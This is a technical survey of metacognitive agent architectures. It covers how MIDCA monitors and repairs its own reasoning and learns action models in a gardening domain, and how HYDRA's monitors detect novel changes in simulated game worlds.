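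## Monitoring the reasoning itself: MIDCA's second loop

When a Soar agent resolves an impasse, it deletes most of the reasoning that led to the answer. A MIDCA agent instead keeps a record of each reasoning step. A second loop checks that record while the agent is working, looking for problems such as a planning step that produced no plan, rather than for objects such as parcels or doors.

### The two cycles

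MIDCA's lower cycle is the object level and its upper cycle is the meta-level. Each has six phases, and the first and last phases have different names in the two cycles.

| Phase | Lower cycle | Upper cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive / monitor | Turns sensor data into objects and relations. | Fetches the record of recent reasoning. |
| Interpret | Compares the situation with expectations, tries to explain any mismatch, and may add a goal. | Does the same for the record of reasoning. |
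| Evaluate | Drops goals the agent has achieved. | Drops goals about reasoning that the agent has achieved. |
| Intend | Commits to one or more waiting goals. | Commits to goals about reasoning. |
| Plan | Finds actions that will change the world. | Finds steps that will change the lower cycle. |
| Act / control | Executes the next action. | Carries out those steps. |

*MIDCA, Version 1.4*, the architecture's manual (by Dannenhauer, Brown and colleagues), illustrates the lower cycle with a chicken called Clucky, who starts on the right side of a road. Perceive copies this state into memory. Interpret asks the user for a goal, and the user wants Clucky on the left. Evaluate does nothing, because the agent hasn't yet committed to the goal. Intend commits to it, Plan returns the single action "cross left", and Act executes it. On the next pass, Perceive finds Clucky on the left, Interpret finds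 nothing unexpected, and Evaluate removes the goal.

In the 2021 account by Cox and colleagues, the lower cycle waits at the end of each phase while a whole upper cycle runs, so the upper cycle runs six times for every lower cycle. MIDCA version 1.4 runs the upper cycle even more often, between the *modules* that make up a phase. Interpret, for instance, can have one module that detects mismatches, one that explains them and one that generates goals. The upper cycle can therefore intervene after a failed explanation, before the agent has chosen a new goal.

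### The self-model and the trace

To check its reasoning, the agent needs a description of how reasoning normally goes. Cox and colleagues give it a *self-model*, Ω = (Sᴹ, Aᴹ, ω), which has the same form as the planner's model of the world, Σ = (S, A, γ). Sᴹ is the set of possible mental states, Aᴹ is the set of mental actions, and ω maps a mental state and a mental action to the next mental state.

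A mental state has seven parts. Here is what they might contain for the delivery robot after it has pushed at the locked door and noticed that the door is still shut:

| Part of the mental state | Delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Current goal | Parcel in the office |
| Goal agenda | Parcel in the office; battery charged |
| Current plan | Open door, drive through, put down |
| World state | Robot in the mail room, holding the parcel; door closed |
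| Discrepancies | Door expected open, observed closed |
| Explanations | None yet |
| Last action | Open door |

There are eight mental actions. Five are the lower phases Perceive, Evaluate, Intend, Plan and Act. The other three are the parts of Interpret, which are detecting discrepancies, explaining them and inserting a goal.

The *cognitive trace* lists alternating mental states and mental actions in the order they occurred: ⟨s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, …, aₙ, sₙ⟩. If s₅ is the state in the table, then a₅ was "detect discrepancies" and a₆ will be "explain". Version 1.4 stores the trace as an ordered dictionary, which the upper cycle can search by phase and by pass through the loop. Each entry holds a module's inputs and outputs.

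The trace grows with every step, so version 1.3 cut it down to the most recent phase before examining it. This keeps the check short, but an upper cycle that examines only one phase cannot detect that the planner has returned the same plan six times in a row.

### A goal before planning, a plan after it

A *metacognitive expectation* says what a reasoning step should leave in memory. Cox and colleagues write it as a triple: a condition on the mental state before the step, the mental action, and a condition on the state after it. Their simplest example is

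(g ∈ sᵢ, Plan, π ∈ sᵢ₊₁)

where g is the current goal and π is a plan. If there is a goal in memory when planning starts, there should be a plan in memory when planning ends. The expectation doesn't specify which plan. A self-model that could predict the exact plan would have to do the planning itself.

MIDCA's developers tested this expectation in version 1.3 with a planner that failed to return a plan. The upper cycle found the goal in the trace but no plan after it, adopted the goal of fixing the fault, and replaced the planner. It did not diagnose why planning had failed, because the developers had linked this type of failure directly to a goal.

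A missing plan can be hard to spot when an old plan is still in memory. In one run in the manual, an agent has the goal of putting block C on block B, and a four-step plan that begins by lifting block D off B. After that first step, the user adds the goal of putting A on C. The planner tries to find a plan for both goals and fails. The lower cycle then continues with its old plan, which achieves only the first goal. Checking whether any plan exists would miss the failure, so the upper cycle has to check whether the latest planning step produced one. It can do this because the trace records each module's output.

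Soar detects impasses without expectations about what each step should produce. In MIDCA, the designer has to write these expectations, but can use them to check any step, including those that don't involve a choice. Version 1.4 came with only two expectations, neither tied to a particular task.

The planning expectation would not help the delivery robot. Each time the robot replans at the locked door, it has a goal beforehand and a three-step plan afterwards, so the expectation holds. The robot needs an expectation about a different reasoning step.

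### Surprises the agent can't explain

Cox and colleagues use the example of a gardening agent that has to kill invasive plants and preserve native ones. Its model of spraying omits that herbicide also kills plants in neighbouring squares. The agent sprays an invasive plant, and the native plant next to it dies.

This is an ordinary discrepancy between the world and the agent's expectations, so the lower cycle tries to explain it. If the agent had seen another gardener spraying the native plant, it could attribute the plant's death to that gardener and adopt the goal of preventing a repeat. The agent's reasoning would have worked as it should, so the upper cycle would have nothing to correct.

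If nobody else is in the garden, the agent finds no explanation. That violates a second expectation:

(discrepancy ∈ sᵢ, Explain, explanation ∈ sᵢ₊₁)

The upper cycle must now find out why the agent's reasoning failed to explain the dead plant. One possible cause is that the agent's knowledge of spraying is incomplete.

The same expectation would catch the delivery robot's problem. If the robot sees a colleague leaning on the door, it can explain why the door stayed shut and ask the colleague to move. If it finds no explanation, the upper cycle intervenes, and the robot has a reason to question its model of "open door".

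This keeps many everyday mishaps away from the upper cycle, but any explanation, even a wrong one, satisfies the expectation. If another gardener had been spraying nearby but had missed the native plant, the agent might still blame that gardener and keep its faulty model. Mistaken preferences go unnoticed in Soar in a similar way.

### The arsonist experiment

In 2016 MIDCA's developers tested how much it helps an agent to explain ordinary surprises. Their agent built towers in a simulated blocks world, with square blocks for walls and pyramids for roofs. It scored one point for every piece of a completed tower that was not on fire. Blocks could catch fire during construction, and the developers varied the probability of this from 0 to 0.9. They compared three versions of the agent:

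- One pursued only the building goals it was given and ignored fires.
- One used a classifier, trained on examples, that responded to a burning block with the goal of putting the fire out.
- One looked for a cause. It expected a block to be clear, found it burning, inferred that an arsonist might have lit it, and adopted the goal of catching the arsonist.

The version that looked for a cause scored almost perfectly because catching the arsonist prevented later fires. The classifier did better than ignoring fires, but this advantage disappeared as fires became more common.

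The third agent's success depended on knowledge its designers had supplied. According to Dannenhauer and colleagues, MIDCA retrieves a stored pattern in which a criminal lights an object and the heat makes it burn. The agent can break this chain by removing either the criminal or the lighter, and it chooses to remove the criminal. The simulated world contained an arsonist, so the stored explanation was right. An agent without that pattern in its library, or in a world where faulty wiring caused the fires, would probably have done worse.

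The experiment tested only the lower cycle. The three agents differed in how they chose goals for acting on the world, and none of the comparisons involved switching the upper cycle on or off. At that point, the developers' only evidence for the upper cycle was the case of the replaced planner.

### Hindsight, insight and foresight

Cox and colleagues divide metacognition into three forms by when it happens. An agent uses *explanatory* metacognition to examine a reasoning step that has failed, as in the garden example. It uses *immediate* metacognition to control its reasoning as it happens, which Cox and colleagues compare to hand-eye coordination. It uses *anticipatory* metacognition to predict that its reasoning will fail and try to avoid the failure.

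MIDCA's main achievement is explanatory metacognition, which took several versions to build. In version 1.4, the upper cycle could detect discrepancies, but explanation and goal generation were simple hand-written steps. The Evaluate phase had no code because the upper cycle always achieved its goals in one pass. The control phase could add a module, remove one or transform a goal. Cox and colleagues describe their 2021 system, which also explains failures and learns from them, as the first complete implementation of the upper cycle. That system's upper cycle still handled only one goal at a time, and its plans were very short.

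Immediate metacognition is left to future research, while anticipatory metacognition is partly built. Its trigger is a *suspended goal*, which the agent has set aside because, for example, it lacks the resources to achieve it. Suppose the delivery robot has sixty parcels and enough battery for forty. The lower cycle suspends twenty deliveries. The upper cycle treats these as a sign that planning for them would fail, and looks for another robot to take them over. To choose one, it must reason about what the other robots know and can do. The lower cycle then makes the request and negotiates.

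Version 1.4 did not include this kind of delegation. The 2021 paper only outlines it, but three of its authors report supporting experiments elsewhere.

### The Metacognitive Loop and Meta-AQUA

In their 2011 proposal for MIDCA, Cox and colleagues drew on two systems they had already built. One was the Metacognitive Loop. The program it attaches to, the *host*, supplies its expectations, such as "be at location X within ten seconds" for the action of going there, along with its sensor readings. The module then repeats three steps:

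1. *Note* any mismatch between expectations and readings.
2. *Assess* what kind of failure could have caused it.
3. *Guide* the host towards a response, such as trying again, recalibrating a sensor or asking for help.

The module stores its knowledge in three linked networks of concepts: signs of trouble, types of failure and responses. It treats these as a Bayesian network, which lets it calculate the probability of each type of failure from the signs of trouble it observes. It then picks the response with the highest expected net benefit. The central concepts are abstract enough to apply to many host systems, and researchers also used versions of the module for dialogue systems and an arcade tank game.

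The other system was Meta-AQUA, the story-reading program, which needs much more knowledge about each failure. It recognises three symptoms, including *contradictions* between what it expected and what happened. In an *impasse*, a narrower term here than in Soar, it tries to form an expectation and can't. In a *surprise*, it had no expectation and hadn't tried to form one.

Cox and colleagues illustrate Meta-AQUA's approach with a person who calls a new acquaintance Bill when his name is John. The symptom is a contradiction between the two names, and the cause is that the cues in the conversation didn't match how the person had filed the name in memory. Meta-AQUA stores explanations, called *meta-explanation patterns*, that link symptoms to causes like this one. Each pattern also points to the part of memory that may be at fault and suggests what to learn, in this case a better way of filing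 the name.

The Metacognitive Loop had no model of memory and only a weak one of perception. Neither it nor Meta-AQUA kept a memory of its own experiences or could identify which tasks it was good at. MIDCA took the separation of levels from the Metacognitive Loop and its approach to explanation from Meta-AQUA.

The six phases came from Donald Norman's 1986 model of how people use computers. In Norman's example, someone wants to justify a document's text. They form an intention, plan which commands to use and carry them out. They look at the page, interpret the change and judge whether it is what they wanted. Cox and colleagues added memory, allowed goals to change, and repeated the cycle one level up to monitor the reasoning itself.

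### What other architectures record

MIDCA's trace is one of many designs for recording an agent's own reasoning. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 101 reports on about three dozen architectures that keep such records. Designers have to decide how much to store, because a detailed record takes up space and is slow to search, but a sparse one may leave out the step that went wrong.

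A 2002 system by Catriona Kennedy and Aaron Sloman keeps a detailed log of every rule that fires and every check of whether a rule applies. During a training period, it learns which events occur in every normal cycle. If one of them later fails to occur, the system infers that a rule is damaged and restores it from a backup. The log must be complete, because otherwise a missing event might have occurred without being logged.

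Metacat, which solves letter-string analogy puzzles, stores only a few dozen of the hundreds of events in a typical run, including its main ideas and the "snags" where an idea didn't work. This record is enough for it to detect when it keeps producing the same wrong answer and to suppress, for a while, the ideas that led to it. A similar record would help the delivery robot detect that it was repeating its plan. Another architecture, CARINA, records how long its mental functions take and checks for unusual delays.

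The records also differ in structure. Meta-AQUA stores its trace as a graph whose links show which states made a reasoning step possible and what the step produced. In one story, running out of petrol leads to the inference that the driver should have filled the tank earlier. The graph can also include a fact the program should have remembered but didn't, so a later search can find the omission.

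MIDCA's trace is simpler than Meta-AQUA's graph. It was first a linked list and later a dictionary, and both versions store the inputs and outputs of whole phases or modules. Nolte and colleagues consider this less expressive, and they could not establish how MIDCA matches Meta-AQUA's explanation patterns against the trace. The upper cycle can detect from the trace that the gardening agent failed to explain the dead plant, but to find out why, it also needs stored knowledge about how reasoning goes wrong.

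## From diagnosis to a learning goal: how MIDCA corrects an action model

The gardening agent sprays an invasive plant and can't explain why the native plant next to it then dies. In the 2021 version of MIDCA, the upper cycle works out why the explanation is missing, adopts the goal of learning about spraying, and rewrites the agent's definition of the action.

### Explaining the missing explanation

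MIDCA's story about the arsonist is an *explanation pattern*, a stored causal account of events in the world. The upper cycle has a separate library of meta-explanation patterns, like those in Meta-AQUA, for the agent's own reasoning.

Before using the pattern for the garden, MIDCA checks that it applies: the lower cycle must be in its Interpret phase, and a native plant must have died. The pattern then gives three joint causes for the missing explanation:

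- The agent carried out the spray action.
- No other agent was nearby.
- The agent's knowledge of spraying is incomplete.

The upper cycle forms a goal by negating one of these causes. The agent can't undo the spraying, and adding a second gardener would only introduce someone else who could be responsible, so the useful goal is to complete the agent's knowledge of spraying. Cox and colleagues write this goal as (learned spray, sᵢ₊₁), meaning that the agent should have learned about "spray" by the next state.

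MIDCA retrieves this diagnosis ready-made and does not test it against alternatives. If frost had killed the native plant just after the agent sprayed, all the checks would still succeed and the agent would conclude that its model of spraying was incomplete. Mohammad, Cox and Molineaux outlined this kind of learning a year earlier in *Rebel Agents That Adapt to Goal Expectation Failures* (2020) and stated the assumption behind it, that no external factors influence what an action does.

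### A learning goal and a one-step plan

MIDCA has three kinds of meta-level goal: learning new knowledge, changing the reasoning method, and changing the agent's goals. For example, a builder short of mortar might change its goal to building a tower without it.

The upper cycle commits to the learning goal and passes it to a planner. MIDCA uses Fast Downward Stone Soup, a general-purpose planner that normally looks for actions in the world. Here it looks for learning steps, which MIDCA's developers also defined in PDDL. With shorter variable names, the relevant action is:

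```
(:action perform-learning
  :parameters (?a - operator ?s - state)
  :precondition (and (has-discrepancy ?s)
                     (outdated ?a)
                     (caused_discrepancy ?a))
  :effect (learned ?a ?s))
```

The agent can take this step if the current state contains a discrepancy, its model of some action is out of date, and that same action caused the discrepancy. All three conditions hold for "spray", so the planner returns a plan with "perform-learning" as its only step.

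In this definition, learning always succeeds, just as "open door" always succeeds in the delivery robot's model. The planner therefore cannot predict that learning might produce a wrong rule or no rule.

### Inducing the missing effect

MIDCA carries out this step with FOIL, the First-Order Inductive Learner, which Ross Quinlan published in 1990. FOIL takes positive and negative examples of a concept and background facts, then searches for an if-then rule that fits them. It builds the rule gradually, using a measure from information theory to choose each addition. MIDCA supplies examples from plans that failed.

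Suppose the dead plant was directly north of the square that the agent sprayed. FOIL then learns this rule, in which p and q are squares and t1 and t2 are times:

```
spray(q, t2) :- spray(p, t1), adj_time(t2, t1), adj_north(p, q)
```

The part after ":-" is the condition. If the agent sprays square p, the result is as if it had also sprayed the square to the north a moment later. MIDCA compares the rule with its current definition of "spray" and adds the missing part as a conditional effect:

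```
(forall (?q - mapgrid)
  (when (adj_north ?p ?q)
    (and (not (native-at ?q))
         (not (invasive-at ?q)))))
```

In the corrected model, spraying square p removes any plant, native or invasive, from the square to its north. The herbicide also spreads in other directions, so the agent must encounter more failures before its model is complete.

FOIL can build rules only from relations the designers have supplied, such as "adjacent to the north". The same method could correct the delivery robot's "open door" action only if the robot's description of the world included whether the door was locked.

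The lower cycle then resumes with the new definition. When the planner predicts that spraying will kill a native plant, the agent can look for a different square to spray. In one of Cox and colleagues' examples, an invasive plant is at (3,2) and a native one at (3,3). Spraying at (3,1) would reach only the invasive plant, but the agent may not spray there because it is outside the garden. Every permitted square within reach of the invasive plant is also within reach of the native one, so the agent can save the native plant only by refusing the goal of removing the invasive one.

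### The plant-protection experiments

Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues (2018) created this garden in *The Ideal Rebellion* as a test for agents that can refuse orders. Cox and colleagues used a 10 by 10 grid with plants only in the central 36 squares, where the agent had to preserve every native plant and remove every invasive one. They compared a standard planning agent with the metacognitive agent, which could learn about spraying and reject harmful goals.

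They ran two experiments, one with a 75:25 ratio of native to invasive plants and the other with a 60:40 ratio. In each, they varied the number of goals from 1 to 20 and generated 100 random trials at each number, for a total of 2,000 trials.

The learning agent achieved a larger share of its goals than the standard agent in both experiments, although the share fell for both agents as the number of goals rose. With 20 goals and a 75:25 ratio, the learning agent's median score was well above the standard agent's, and its scores varied much less. Its median was still below 20 because some goals conflict even with a perfect model.

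The learning agent kept what it learned from one trial to the next as the problems got harder, and its model was complete by the time it reached the 20-goal problems. The results therefore don't show how quickly it would learn on hard problems alone.

The advantage was smaller at 60:40. Cox and colleagues attribute this to fewer cases of native plants next to invasive ones, which is true for each invasive plant but not for the garden as a whole. With 20 plants, a 75:25 ratio gives 15 native and 5 invasive plants, or 75 possible native–invasive pairs. A 60:40 ratio gives 12 and 8, or 96 pairs. The score depends on how many native plants the agent saves by leaving one invasive plant alone. At 60:40, each invasive plant has fewer native neighbours on average. Each native plant also has more invasive neighbours, so the agent may have to leave several alone to save it.

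The scoring also rewards caution. If each plant counts as one goal, as in Cox and colleagues' worked example, an agent that never sprayed would achieve 15 of 20 goals at 75:25 and 12 of 20 at 60:40. Comparing the two agents would have shown how much of the learning agent's score came from avoiding harm and how much from removing invasive plants safely.

Boggs and colleagues had already found that the value of refusing depends on the scoring. Their agents knew from the start how herbicide spreads. When the agents held to their refusals more often, more native plants survived, but so did more invasive ones. If the researchers equally weighted the percentage of native plants saved and the percentage of invasive plants removed, the agents' persistence did not change the overall score.

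### What produced the gain

In their slides for the 2021 paper, Cox and colleagues describe the standard agent as having no metacognition, learning or goal reasoning. It sprays every invasive plant, whatever is growing nearby. The metacognitive agent differs in all three respects, so we cannot attribute the experimental gain to the upper cycle alone.

Mohammad and colleagues had tested refusal without learning in the same domain, using a 6 by 6 grid and 2,000 scenarios. Their agent already had a model that let it predict the harm from spraying. After losing its first native plant, it checked each remaining goal and refused any that would lead to the loss of another. It outperformed a standard agent that never refused. The refusals took place entirely in the lower cycle.

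Refusal alone can't explain the 2021 result, though, because an agent has no reason to refuse until it learns that herbicide spreads. It's unclear whether learning this requires an upper cycle. A simpler agent could run FOIL whenever a plant died unexpectedly, update "spray" and then refuse harmful goals. It would lack MIDCA's safeguard against changing its model when another gardener had killed the plant, but the experiments varied only the plants and the number of goals, so they didn't test that safeguard.

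Cox and colleagues anticipate requests for such a comparison and call it "problematic from our point of view". They regard deliberate, goal-driven learning as itself metacognitive, because the agent has to consider why its reasoning failed and decide what to learn. On this view, an agent that learned deliberately without metacognition would be a contradiction. They acknowledge that this conflicts with standard accounts of learning, including those of other researchers who build cognitive systems.

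The reply settles what to call the learning, but researchers could still compare MIDCA with an agent that runs FOIL directly. If both did equally well, the explanation pattern, the learning goal and the meta-level planner would have added nothing in this garden.

Cox and colleagues also accept that reasoning about reasoning can waste time when an agent must act quickly. They leave conflicts between meta-level goals, and more complex meta-level plans, to future work. They expect harder problems to be fairly straightforward to solve, given the progress in ordinary planning, but a one-step plan gives little evidence for this.

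### An earlier test of learning goals

Planning helps more when an agent has several ways to learn. Cox and Ram (1999), in *Introspective multistrategy learning*, studied this in Meta-AQUA, the story-reading program, whose learning methods could interfere with each other. For example, if one method deletes low-confidence memories before another raises the confidence of useful ones, the program may lose a memory that the second method would have strengthened. Meta-AQUA therefore used its learning goals to plan which methods to run and in what order.

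A learning goal can also change while the program is pursuing it. In one story, a police dog barks at a rug that hides drugs. Meta-AQUA already has an explanation that dogs bark at containers holding drugs, but it doesn't retrieve it because a rug isn't a container. It therefore sets a goal to learn a new explanation. When it tries to store the new explanation, it finds the old one and changes its goal to reorganising its memory. It then stores a combined explanation that it can retrieve for hiding places, including both rugs and containers.

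Cox and Ram compared three versions of the program on six sequences totaling 166 stories. The first planned its learning from explicit goals. The second made the same kind of diagnosis but ran the corresponding learning methods in random order. The third didn't learn. The program earned one point for asking a question about a surprising or interesting event, another for giving any answer, and a third if the researcher judged the answer correct. The table includes figures for the fourth sequence, in which the learning methods interacted most.

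| | Learning goals | Random order | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per sequence | 93.67 | 76.00 | 46.67 |
| Correct answers, fourth sequence | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| Attempts to learn, fourth sequence | 8 | 26 | 0 |

The version with learning goals scored highest on every sequence, but its lead over random ordering ranged from 4 to 37 points. On one story, random ordering scored lower than no learning.

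This is closer to the comparison missing from the 2021 study, because two versions learned and only one used learning goals. It doesn't test the value of diagnosis, because both versions used it. Random order is also a weak alternative, since a programmer could have chosen a sensible fixed order, which Cox and Ram didn't test.

They tentatively suggest using the extra reasoning if the available learning methods can interfere with each other, and otherwise going directly from the diagnosis to the repair. The gardening agent has only FOIL, so by this rule it could skip the learning goal and the meta-level plan.

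## Noticing that the world has changed: HYDRA's monitors

MIDCA's upper cycle re-examines an action's definition when the agent meets a surprise it can't explain. A HYDRA agent relies mainly on measuring the gap between what its model predicted and what happened, and it re-examines the model when the gap is too large. Klenk, Piotrowski and colleagues introduced HYDRA (Hypothesis-Guided Model Revision over Multiple Aligned Representations) in *Model-Based Novelty Adaptation for Open-World AI*.

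*Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* divides the problem into two parts: detecting when the environment has changed, and finding revised knowledge that makes performance acceptable again. HYDRA handles the first part with its monitors and the second by searching for a model repair.

### What counts as a novelty

Mohan and colleagues define a novelty as an unexpected and unknown shift that permanently alters the environment's composition, its dynamics or its interactions with the agent. They build on *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (2020), in which Langley called for agents that can respond to "sudden, long-term changes" in their environments.

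An environment E has six parts: its states, the agent's actions, the events outside the agent's control, a transition function, the goals, and an observation function that determines what the agent perceives. A novelty is a function ν that changes at least one of these parts to produce a new environment, ν(E) = E′.

The definition excludes noise, chance and hidden information that are permanent features of the environment. Suppose the delivery robot's camera always misjudges the door's position by a centimetre or so (noise), the door sticks one time in twenty (chance), and a closed cupboard hides some of the parcels (hidden information). None of these is a novelty. If the door begins to stick half the time, that is a novelty because the transition probabilities have changed. A lasting scratch on the camera lens is also a novelty because it changes the observation function.

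Novelty also depends on the agent. A lock on the door is new to a robot whose model doesn't include locks, but not to one whose model does.

The agent can't observe directly that a change is permanent, so it has to infer this from repeated evidence. To simplify the problem, Mohan and colleagues introduce only one novelty in each trial of their experiments. The agent plays a series of episodes, and the novelty appears after a number of episodes unknown to the agent and lasts until the end of the trial. The researchers defend this limit by analogy with fault diagnosis, where two simultaneous faults are much rarer than one if components fail independently.

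### Eight types of change

The experiments use three simulated worlds. In CartPole++, the agent pushes a cart in four directions to keep a pole upright for 200 steps. In Science Birds, a version of Angry Birds, it launches birds from a slingshot to kill pigs sheltering in block structures. In PogoStick, a task in a version of Minecraft, it gathers materials, trades with other characters and crafts a pogo stick. Mohan and colleagues sorted possible novelties into eight types and tested examples of six.

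| Type | What changes | Tested example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | A property of a known object | The cart becomes ten times heavier. |
| Class | The kinds of object that exist | An orange bird appears. |
| Action | The ways an agent can behave | None |
| Interaction | How objects or agents affect each other | A magician turns objects into pigs. |
| Activity | The rules that particular objects follow | A blue bird splits into five. |
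| Constraints | A law that affects everything | Gravity stops acting on birds. |
| Goals | The agent's purpose | None |
| Processes | Changes that no agent or object causes directly | A storm pushes birds off course. |

The boundaries between types of change are partly a matter of convention. Klenk and colleagues, using four types from Langley's work, classed stronger gravity as a "spatio-temporal" change, whereas Mohan and colleagues list it under constraints. The label doesn't affect HYDRA's monitors, which check for signs of change without first classifying it.

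### The base agent

HYDRA's object level, which Mohan and colleagues call the *base agent*, works in four stages.

*State inference* turns observations into PDDL+ facts and adds assumptions about what the agent can't observe. In Science Birds, the game provides each object's outline and colours, and a classifier identifies its type. The agent then assumes, for example, that a pig has 10 points of life and that gravity is 9.8.

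*Task selection* chooses what to work on next, using priority rules that the designer wrote for each world. In Science Birds, a task is a pig to shoot at. The PogoStick agent first tries to craft the pogo stick, then visits traders to learn what they exchange, and explores other rooms only if it still can't finish.

*Planning* passes the current state and the task's goal to Nyx, a general-purpose PDDL+ planner. *Execution* carries out the plan one action at a time and records a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that the monitors later examine.

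PDDL+ describes a deterministic world, so the agent handles chance by replanning. For example, breaking a tree yields a random number of logs. The model assumes the largest number, and the agent replans if it collects too few.

Mohan and colleagues liken this cycle to those of Soar and ICARUS, another cognitive architecture, and to the belief-desire-intention theory, which describes agents by what they believe, want and have committed to doing. The likeness to Soar is fairly loose, because a Soar agent can reconsider its choice of operator at every decision, whereas a HYDRA agent gets a complete plan from its planner. If the planner fails, or plans repeatedly fail during execution, the base agent can replan or switch to another task, but its model changes only after a signal from the monitors.

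### Unknown objects

The simplest monitor checks whether the agent recognises everything around it. In PogoStick, the game labels each object with its type, so the monitor only has to look up the label in a list.

Science Birds gives no such labels. Mohan and colleagues trained the classifier, a form of logistic regression, on 13,198 examples from ordinary levels. It identified all 13 known object types without error. The monitor reports a possible novelty when the classifier's confidence in its top prediction is below 0.65.

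They then tested the monitor on six kinds of level containing new objects, with ten samples of each, and reported 100 per cent detection. But they also say, without explaining how this fits with that figure, that the classifier mistook a new orange bird for a red one, so the monitor didn't flag it.

The mistake shows a weakness of this method. The classifier has to divide its confidence among the 13 types it knows, so a new object stands out only if it doesn't closely resemble any of them. The agent could still play the levels with the orange bird. A bird that looked red but exploded on landing would be a more serious problem, and this monitor might miss it because it resembles a known type.

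### Plan inconsistency

The second monitor tests the domain model itself. The agent simulates its plan with the model to get a sequence of predicted states, then compares them with the observed states. The *inconsistency score* is

C = (1/|τ|) Σᵢ γⁱ ‖observed stateᵢ − predicted stateᵢ‖

Here τ is the observed trajectory and |τ| is its length. The double bars stand for the distance between two states, usually Euclidean, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The score is zero if every prediction was exact.

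Suppose a very short CartPole++ episode has four states, the distances between prediction and observation are 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06, and γ is 0.9.

| i | Distance | Weight γⁱ | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.0243 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.729 | 0.0437 |

The weighted distances add up to 0.077. Dividing by 4 gives a score of about 0.019, which is more than twice the CartPole++ threshold of 0.009, so the monitor reports a novelty. (Taking |τ| as the number of actions, 3, would give 0.026, with the same outcome.)

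The monitor discounts later mismatches because small sensing and rounding errors build up during an episode. Without the discount, late states could dominate the score even if the world had not changed. The discount also makes the monitor less sensitive to changes whose effects appear late. With γ at 0.9, a mismatch at step 44 has less than 1 per cent of the weight of one at the start.

Dividing by length also gives longer episodes lower scores for the same prediction error. If every prediction is off by the same distance d, the four-state episode scores 0.86d, but a full 200-step episode scores about 0.05d. A γ closer to 1 would narrow this difference.

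Earlier versions of HYDRA used other formulas. *Model-Based Adaptation to Novelty in Open-World AI* (Stern, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2022) used the largest distance between matching states, so a single bad sensor reading could determine the score. In this example, the score would be 0.06. *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023) used the discounted sum without dividing by length, which would give 0.077. A threshold is therefore meaningful only for the formula it was chosen for.

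The delivery robot would get a high score at the locked door. HYDRA can treat true and false as 1 and 0, so if the model predicts that the door is open but the camera shows it closed, the mismatch adds a distance of 1 as soon as the robot pushes. However, a colleague leaning on the door would produce the same score. HYDRA has to rely on the size of the mismatch or on whether it persists, because it doesn't look for an explanation as MIDCA does.

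### What the designer sets by hand

Mohan and colleagues describe HYDRA as domain-independent. The overall architecture and planner are the same in all three worlds, but the monitors need much more tailoring to each world.

| | CartPole++ | Science Birds | PogoStick |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | Euclidean distance in cart position and pole angle | 50 for each pig whose survival the model got wrong, plus the error in each bird's maximum height | Difference in object counts, plus weighted differences in other properties |
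| Threshold | 0.009 | 10 | 2 |
| When the agent declares a novelty | The score exceeds the threshold. | An unknown object appears, or the plan or reward monitor exceeds its threshold for more than three consecutive episodes. | An unknown object appears, or the score exceeds the threshold. |

The designer chooses each threshold from scores in ordinary episodes. The threshold for CartPole++ can be very low because its model is accurate. Science Birds is harder to model, and its agent sometimes fails even on ordinary levels. One pig that survives unexpectedly adds 50 to the score, five times the threshold. The rule about consecutive episodes prevents an isolated miss from setting off a repair, but the agent must therefore play at least four episodes before these monitors can trigger one.

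In PogoStick, the tested novelty increased the number of logs the agent gets from breaking an object. The model predicts two logs per object. If the number rises fivefold, to ten, breaking one object gives a difference of eight, well above the threshold. If it doubles, to four, the difference is exactly two, so on log counts alone the agent must break a second object before the score exceeds the threshold. HYDRA updated its model after the first episode in both cases. The extra logs made the task easier, so a monitor that responded only to failure would have missed the change.

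Mohan and colleagues tried several ways of combining the monitors' signals before settling on these hand-written rules. They list the manually chosen thresholds among HYDRA's limitations. For worlds where the model is too inaccurate for exact comparison, Stern and colleagues suggest either comparing trajectories qualitatively or training a neural network on ordinary episodes to predict the next state.

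### When the states don't line up

In *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) had to change the score for a military simulator in which aircraft attack a radar station while avoiding missiles. Several agents act at once and in continuous time, so an observed state never exactly matches a predicted one. Chao and colleagues considered pairing states close in time, but measurement error would still have been hard to tell from novelty.

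Instead, they compare only the final states. This avoids the timing problem but discards information about when the prediction went wrong, and a deviation that disappears before the battle ends doesn't count. They also had to decide which differences matter most. Unexpectedly losing a friendly aircraft, for example, adds more to the score than misjudging how much damage a target can take.

Severe weather also caused difficulty, because an aircraft that enters a storm may end up almost anywhere. The agent checks whether the aircraft finished further from its expected position than a threshold distance learned from past results, rather than trying to predict the exact outcome. If it did, the agent records that a novelty prevented the movement.

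### Reward divergence

The third monitor checks whether actions earn the reward they used to. Mohan and colleagues built it only for Science Birds. Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues note in *Self-monitoring Adaptive AI Agents Operating in Open Worlds* that the monitor needs an environment that supplies an explicit reward, such as a game score. A delivery robot would have no such reward unless its designer added one.

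The monitor uses a neural network to predict the reward from an image-like description of the level and a proposed shot. The researchers trained and tested it on about 15,000 examples from ordinary levels, where its typical error was 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. During play, the monitor calculates |g(s, a) − r(s, a)|, the absolute difference between the predicted and actual reward for action a in state s, so an unexpectedly high reward counts as much as an unexpectedly low one.

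To test it, Mohan and colleagues mixed shots from ordinary levels with shots from levels containing one novelty, and measured how well the error distinguished the two. They report the *area under the curve*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen shot from a novel level has a larger error than one from an ordinary level, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Novelty | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
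| Gravity stops acting on birds | 0.909 |
| A butterfly gives health to nearby pigs | 0.865 |
| A magician turns objects into pigs | 0.855 |
| A radioactive area kills birds | 0.764 |
| A blue bird splits into five | 0.546 |
| A new styrofoam block appears | 0.536 |
| An orange bird appears | 0.536 |
| A new object teleports birds | 0.530 |
| A storm pushes birds | 0.528 |

The monitor did well when the change affected most shots or directly altered how many pigs survived. On the last five novelties, it did little better than chance. The storm starts at a set time, so the monitor may have scored low on it because many shots in those levels flew through calm air.

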